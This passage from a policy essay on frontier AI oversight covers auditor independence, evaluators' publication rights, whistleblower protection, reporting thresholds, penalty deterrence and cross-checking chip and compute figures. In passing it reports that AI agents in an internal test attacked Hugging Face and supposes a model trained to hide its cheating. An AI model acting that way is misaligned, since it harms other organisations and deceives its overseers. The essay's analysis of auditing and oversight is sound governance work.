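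A regulator can't use these results to work out how many queries a frontier audit needs. Two of the tasks used tiny models, "compute" meant the size of a probe with at most 200,000 parameters, and better methods might achieve more with the same resources. The experiment also didn't test logs, documents or interviews, which the Hugging Face investigators relied on. The main lesson for a drafter is to start with the question the audit has to answer. A law that only grants "access to the model" might give a fairness auditor more access than necessary and an auditor looking for fraud too little.

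### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

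The factories in the control group carried on as before. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. This modest reduction came from changing how the auditors worked, while the pollution limits stayed the same.

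The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have done little without the repeated measurements.

AI developers are in much the same position as the factories in the control group, because they choose their auditors and sometimes pay them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund its work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. Evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it,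 which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Accenture.

METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to its *Featured Research* page. This arrangement is clearly better than payment, but an unpaid auditor can still lose its access. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They also stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a company's power to refuse the next investigation evidently influences even careful auditors.

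A law could copy most of the Gujarat system. Developers would pay into a fund, a regulator would assign auditors at random, and a second team would repeat part of each audit. The second team could easily rerun a capability test, just as an inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. It would struggle to check a judgement, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release, because repeating a measurement can't settle that. Random assignment would also be difficult with so few qualified auditors. According to Reuters, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse.

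Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Both would help, but a developer could still choose the most lenient accredited firm.

### The dispute over publication

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators.

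Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

AI companies have legitimate secrets, and an evaluator who joins a competitor could take those secrets with them. But a trade secret can also be the most important part of a finding. For example, if a new training method led a model to hide its cheating, readers would need to know about the method to judge whether the next model would do the same.

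Anthropic's agreement with METR handles outside review fairly well. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content, so readers can at least learn when something important is missing.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more restrictive. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that staff switched off a monitor during training. If Apollo finds no other evidence and OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can't report what the engineer said, but it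 can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Part of the dispute would disappear if the full report went to a regulator and only the public version had redactions. Brundage and colleagues suggest this in some cases. The regulator could then judge whether a redaction protected a secret or only spared the developer embarrassment.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can expose false statements without an access agreement because they already have access. They are also most likely to know about a secret model or an omitted test, which are the hardest things for auditors to detect.

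Employees who speak out need some protection. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and to keep the agreements secret. Employees who refused or broke the agreement could lose all the equity they had earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's equity, called the episode embarrassing and promised to end the practice, according to IT Brew's *Sam Altman ‘genuinely embarrassed’ by OpenAI’s ultra-restrictive NDAs* (2024).

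Soon afterwards, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter about confidentiality agreements in the industry. As Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, they asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who go public after the official channels fail. California's SB 53 has since protected some employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those responsible for managing the most serious risks, so an engineer who happens to notice undeclared chips in a data centre might not qualify.

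A secret that many employees know can be hard to keep, even if each of them is unlikely to report it. If 20 people know about a hidden training run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 100 people it is over 99%. This assumes that they decide independently, which is optimistic because colleagues share loyalties and often own stock in the company. If one person is fired for talking, all the others may become more cautious.

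That may already have happened at OpenAI. The company recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He thinks the dismissals could discourage other staff from talking to evaluators. All three researchers have criticised the new assessment terms for making it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

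Brundage and colleagues include rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared compute or theft in their highest assurance level. Rewards seem particularly suitable for undeclared compute, because inspectors can go to the address an employee gives them and count the chips. A tip about a misleading safety test would be harder to confirm, and a regulator would need access to the company's logs to follow it up.

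## Writing the reporting duty

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide who must report, then require reports about other things. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires safety policies, summaries of risk assessments and incident reports, but does not require developers to state how many FLOP they used, how many chips they have or where those chips are. California therefore collects the information that is hardest to check, without the compute and chip figures that would help to check it.

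The table compares that law with five other texts, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government early access to their models.

| Text and status | Who or what it covers | Main content | Timing | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
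|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposed rule, 2024 (lapsed) | Training runs above 10^26 operations, clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Training plans, security, red-team results | Quarterly, with answers to questions in 30 days | Bureau of Industry and Security | No figure given |
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice (in force) | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Training compute, energy use, evaluations, incidents | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; incidents in 2 to 15 days under the code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
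| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Models above 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, risk summaries, incidents | At each release; internal use every three months; incidents in 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Similar to California | Incidents in 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, possibly $3 million for repeat violations |
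| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit | Incidents in 72 hours; audits from 2028 | Emergency management agency, attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force, voluntary) | Models above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Access to the model itself | Up to 30 days before wider early access | A group of agencies including the NSA | None |

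New York's maximum penalty is uncertain because lawyers describe it differently. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts it at $1 million per violation, while Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* puts it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Who must report

In California, any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

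A revenue threshold exempts small firms, and anyone can check whether a listed company meets it. But it works badly for risks from internal use. A well-funded start-up that sells nothing and uses its models only for its own research would not have to send California any summary of these risks, although they are almost the only ones it creates.

Four invented companies show how much the choice of threshold matters. The last column applies an illustrative rule that covers any company spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

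| Company | EU | California | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer: $10 billion revenue, $6 billion research, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered | All duties | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up without products: no revenue, $2 billion research, 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Covered once it offers the model in Europe | Basic duties | Covered | Covered |
| Company that improves smaller models: $2 billion revenue, $1.5 billion research, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
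| Small lab with a dangerous model: $10 million revenue, $30 million research, 4 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if the Commission designates it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for the approach in the last column. They think the law should single out companies rather than models, for example by their spending on AI research and development. One reason they give is that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Another is that many of the risks come from how a company operates as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally.

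A spending threshold would catch the third company, which has found a way to progress without large training runs. It should also stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because a developer has to pay for whatever method works. The drafter would have to define research spending carefully, since a company near the threshold could classify some of its researchers as product development staff.

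Only a capability threshold would reliably cover the small lab, and somebody has to test the lab's model to know that it has crossed the threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation would start with compute and training spending, then have the regulator move to a capability-based definition once a usable one exists. Until then, the drafter can cover more companies by joining the thresholds with "or". California's main duties apply only to companies with both high compute and high revenue. A law that covered companies with either high compute or high research spending, and let the regulator add others based on test results, could cover all four.

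### A threshold that developers can't see

Executive Order 14409 uses a secret capability threshold. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model did.

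Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training its model on them, and a score that the government measures itself doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. She writes that the process ran informally in the review order's first two months, without published criteria or deadlines. During that time, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group for two weeks. The review order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that "being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense,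 2026).

De Mooy suggests publishing the threshold and classifying only the tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Companies could look up the encryption key length or processor speed that required a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. A reporting duty needs some arrangement like this, because a court could hardly fine a company for failing to report that it had crossed a threshold it could not have known.

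### Which figures, and how to define them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal left most of the content of companies' reports to be decided by questions that the bureau would send each company. The questions had to cover four topics but could go beyond them. This would have let officials follow up on anything odd in a company's first answer. It would also have made companies hard to compare, because they might have been asked different questions.

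California requires every developer to publish a fixed list of items. Some are minor, such as the languages a model supports and how to contact the company. The important item is a summary of the company's own risk assessments, but the company chooses what form the summary takes. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which helps only if the summaries contain figures that a machine could compare.

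A better form would have a short list of standard figures that every company reports, followed by questions specific to each company. The law should define each figure in enough detail that two honest companies would count it the same way. The Bureau did this for some terms. Its proposal in the Federal Register defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and expressly included reinforcement learning. The 2023 order had left unclear whether reinforcement learning counted.

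Illinois may already have the power to collect better figures. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must include certain listed details, such as the company's addresses and owners, and "all the information required by the Agency". The agency could arguably add chips and data centres to the form without a new law, although a developer might challenge that in court. New York's new office can also write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

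### How often, and to whom

The 2024 proposal would have required companies to file notices on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering their plans for the next six months. A run planned for 1 December would have appeared in both the July and October notices, so the Bureau could have asked about any change of plan between the two.

Illinois copied California's rule letting large developers choose their own schedule for summaries of internal risk, but added that the agency must agree to updates. If a drafter wants to allow exceptions, the regulator should decide when to grant them.

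Incident reports need a clear starting point as well as a deadline. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, while Illinois gives them 72 hours from learning enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The Illinois rule leaves less room for a long internal investigation before the deadline starts to run. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but reported it only on 10 September. The breach doesn't seem to meet either law's definition of an incident, which is narrow and nearly the same in both. If it had, California's limit would have required a report by 27 August, and Illinois's by 15 August.

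The definition can also exclude the most important models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a federal duty to report incidents "involving deployed models". A month later, agents in an internal test attacked Hugging Face. The proposal would have covered that attack only if "deployed" included internal use, as it does in the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation. California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, but its duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment.

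New York's office is probably the American recipient best suited to the work. It belongs to the state's financial regulator, and large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California and Illinois send reports to emergency agencies, which are used to acting quickly but not to auditing a company's figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the federal work to the Commerce Department or divide it among several agencies. OpenAI would have companies give CAISI, the government's testing centre, measurements of AI's progress in improving itself. CAISI would need more staff and permanent legal status.

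A company that must report to several offices should be able to send them all the same document. All three states let a developer meet at least the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, once the state has approved one. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* describes New York's version.

### Keeping reports confidential

The states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public records laws. California also lets only staff with "a specific need to know" see the summaries. When developers publish required documents, they can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

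The public will instead get combined figures. From January 2027, California's emergency office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. Readers may still recognize a company from a distinctive incident, such as its agents breaking into a platform for sharing AI models. The public may also learn very little, because an office that receives only a few reports can't say much about them without revealing whose they are.

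Illinois law lets auditors see unredacted documents but gives the state's own officials access to the audit report "with redactions". The attorney general could presumably demand the rest in an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. A drafter should provide for two versions of the report, a complete one for the regulator and a redacted one for everyone else.

Confidentiality also protects the recipient from criticism. According to De Mooy, soon after the June order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. She proposes that the government publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, and that an inspector general or Congress be told if the agency fails to publish them. A reporting law could put the same duty on its regulator, which could publish how many reports it received,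 checked and found to be wrong without revealing anything about a particular model.

### How the regulator checks

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits. New York's law originally included them too, but lawmakers dropped them. The Illinois audit covers a developer's compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies them. The law also does not require the auditor to count chips.

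*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. The report also says that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. For now, the law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It does not authorize routine inspections, whereas the European Commission can demand documents and have a model evaluated.

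Under the plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, government examiners would check every covered developer from the start. Accredited private firms could later take over some of the work, and a marked difference between two examiners' findings would lead to a review. A regulator could also compare a developer's own figures in this way, if the law requires the developer to report figures that should agree with each other.

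### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will report honestly if

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the regulator detects a false report and punishes it, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by misreporting. If the gain is $50 million and the chance of punishment is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $250 million.

A gain of $50 million is modest for a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day. If a new model adds 10% to that revenue, a false safety report that lets the company release the model five days early brings in about $55 million in sales, before costs.

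| Maximum penalty | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in Illinois) | Impossible |
| $3 million (a later violation in Illinois) | Impossible |
| $30 million (an earlier version of New York's law, later violations) | Impossible |
| $60 million (3% of a $2 billion turnover) | Over 83% |
| $1.2 billion (3% of a $40 billion turnover) | Over 4.2% |

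California's penalty can't deter such a company from making one false statement, even if the state is certain to catch it. The limit applies to each violation, so the state would have to prove at least 51 false statements before the total exceeded $50 million, compared with 18 in Illinois. An analysis for the California Legislature reports that lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. The higher maximum would have made little difference to this calculation.

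The chance of punishment is also lower than the chance of detection. SB 53 exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If the state detects half of all false reports and can defeat that defence in a fifth of those cases, the chance of punishment, p, is 10%. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without risking the fine.

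The European maximum is high enough to deter large companies, and the Commission can impose it for misleading answers to its questions as well as for other breaches of the rules. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the company with a $40 billion turnover expected a fine of a tenth of the maximum, or $120 million, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 42% to deter it. A percentage of turnover also does little to deter a company with large investors and hardly any revenue, which would face a maximum of €15 million. Basing the fine on research spending where that is higher than turnover would fix this.

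A company that breaks the rules may face lawsuits, lose customers or attract closer supervision, as well as being fined. Belfield proposes a stronger sanction, barring such companies from acquiring large concentrations of advanced chips. Illinois has a similar restriction on paper. Its law bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, or $365,000 a year.

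A harsh penalty can make reports worse if it also punishes honest mistakes, because a company will have its lawyers remove anything uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes protecting developers that find and correct their own errors in good faith. A drafter should combine that protection with a high maximum penalty for deliberate falsehood, and set a deadline after which a correction no longer counts as voluntary, such as the day the regulator first asks about the figure.

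### Updating the rule

Each text leaves updates to a different body. The European Commission can change the compute threshold itself, and the American Commerce Department could have done the same under the 2024 proposal. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the legislature can make the changes.

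California instructs the department to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether parties other than the developer can verify it. The present threshold of 10^26 FLOP meets the first criterion well but the last poorly. Total chips or audited research spending would be easier for outsiders to verify. However, the instructions apply only to which companies are covered, and nobody has to review whether the reports themselves contain anything an outsider could verify.

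Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and that the whole law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a law that technology may have made outdated, but it also lets the reporting duty lapse if Congress is deadlocked that year. When a definition changes, companies should have to report under both the old and new versions for a year so that the regulator can still follow the trend.

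Congress may replace some of these rules. In August 2026, De Mooy wrote that the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act combined transparency requirements, independent audits and security tests, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents that companies report to it. On 10 November, *Trust but Verify* described the federal government as still working through these questions. The main dispute is over how a federal law should affect state laws. OpenAI wants it to override state rules on the same risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let federal compliance satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule is at least as protective, and would let states set stricter rules.

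### A specimen schedule

The schedule below covers both observable inputs and internal metrics, and pairs each reported figure with a record that could contradict it. It assumes that chip sellers and cloud providers also report their large customers to the regulator.

| Report | Deadline | Main content | What the regulator compares it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | Every January, and within 30 days of a change of more than 10% | Chips by type, owned and rented, with their locations and power | Suppliers' reports, cloud contracts, electricity meters |
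| Division of compute | Within 30 days of the end of each quarter | Chip-hours for each use, including idle time; AI's part in research; the share of agents' work that the company monitors | The chips declared, samples of job logs, financial accounts |
| Test results | For each model, before release or wide internal use | Scores, test conditions, omitted tests, itemised training compute, the company's judgement of the danger | Independent reruns, job logs |
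| Incidents | Short notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, details on request | What happened, when, how the company found out, whom it affected | Logs of the organisations affected, the company's list of suspected incidents |

Figures that change slowly would be due once a year, and those that could signal danger would be due within days. The company would also have to give notice before starting any very large training run, as in the 2024 proposal. Most of the detail would go only to the regulator. After a few months, the public could see each company's rounded total compute and the shares that go to research and to customers.

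### When two figures disagree

Suppose a company declares 400,000 chips in January, but its suppliers report that they have sold or rented it 450,000, after allowing for registered resales. The declaration is 11% lower than the suppliers' figure. If the rule allows a difference of 5%, the regulator asks for an explanation. The company has 14 days to answer, the period the Bureau proposed in 2024 for correcting an incomplete report. If the other 50,000 chips are still in boxes, an inspector can count them.

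The limit should be wide enough that honest companies rarely exceed it. If honest declarations typically differ from suppliers' records by about 3% in either direction, around one in 20 would fall short by more than 5%. Among 15 companies, that would lead to less than one unnecessary inquiry a year.

The quarterly report gives a second check because its categories include idle time, so the company has to account for all its chip-hours. Over a 91-day quarter, 400,000 chips provide about 874 million chip-hours, and the company's figures have to add up to roughly that total. If they add up to 764 million, the missing 110 million chip-hours are about what 50,000 chips would provide in the quarter. If those chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a model that the company should have reported.

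Other mismatches have several possible explanations. Suppose a company reports that it trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold, while its job log shows 90 million H100-hours for the run. At 40% utilisation, that would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold. The two figures agree if utilisation was only 25%, which is low but possible. The regulator should ask for records from the chips before it accuses the company of misreporting.

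A mismatch can also involve internal metrics alone. If a company's tests found that a model could hardly hack anything, and its agents then broke into another organisation's systems, either the tests were too easy or the model had help. The regulator would ask to see the results for similar models and have independent testers rerun the tests with a better set-up.

These comparisons also improve deterrence. If ordinary audits catch 10% of false reports, and the comparisons catch half of the rest, the chance of detection rises to 55%. At that rate, a penalty of $91 million is enough to deter a false report that would gain the developer $50 million. A penalty of $1 million would be too small even if every false report were caught.

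A careful company could still falsify all its figures consistently. It would have to hide the same chips from its supplier's report, its electricity bill and its own job log, and falsifying each additional record would require help from more people. Comparing these records would be much less useful against a company that declares all its chips but misdescribes what some of them are doing, because only the job logs and the people who ran the jobs could contradict it.

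### Cost, secrecy and security

The Bureau estimated that complying with its 2024 proposal would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The specimen schedule would take considerably more work because it needs detailed job logs and independent tests. The largest developers can handle this work, and they already need many of these records to bill customers and manage their chips. The burden could be serious for a smaller company, so a drafter could require only the chip declaration and incident reports from companies just above the threshold.

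Developers also worry about their trade secrets, since a breakdown of compute can reveal their research priorities. The regulator can keep the exact figures confidential and publish only rounded ones after a delay. It can count the chip-hours spent on an algorithm without knowing how the algorithm works. Some secrets will still reach officials who may later work for a competitor, so the law should restrict such moves and punish leaks.

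The security objection is the hardest to answer. One office would hold the locations of the most valuable data centres, the results of tests for dangerous abilities and descriptions of weak safeguards, all of which a foreign intelligence service would want. The Bureau recognised the problem in 2024 and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store the data. No public source shows which safeguards failed, though satellite images already show where the largest sites are.

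A regulator can reduce the danger by holding less sensitive material. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read such material on the company's premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. A regulator could collect the totals and leave the job logs and most dangerous test results with the developer, where inspectors could read them when they had a reason to. The developer would file a hash of the logs each quarter so that inspectors could detect any later changes. This would make comparisons between companies slower, and a hash can't prove that the logs were accurate when the company made them, but these drawbacks are probably worth accepting for the most dangerous material.
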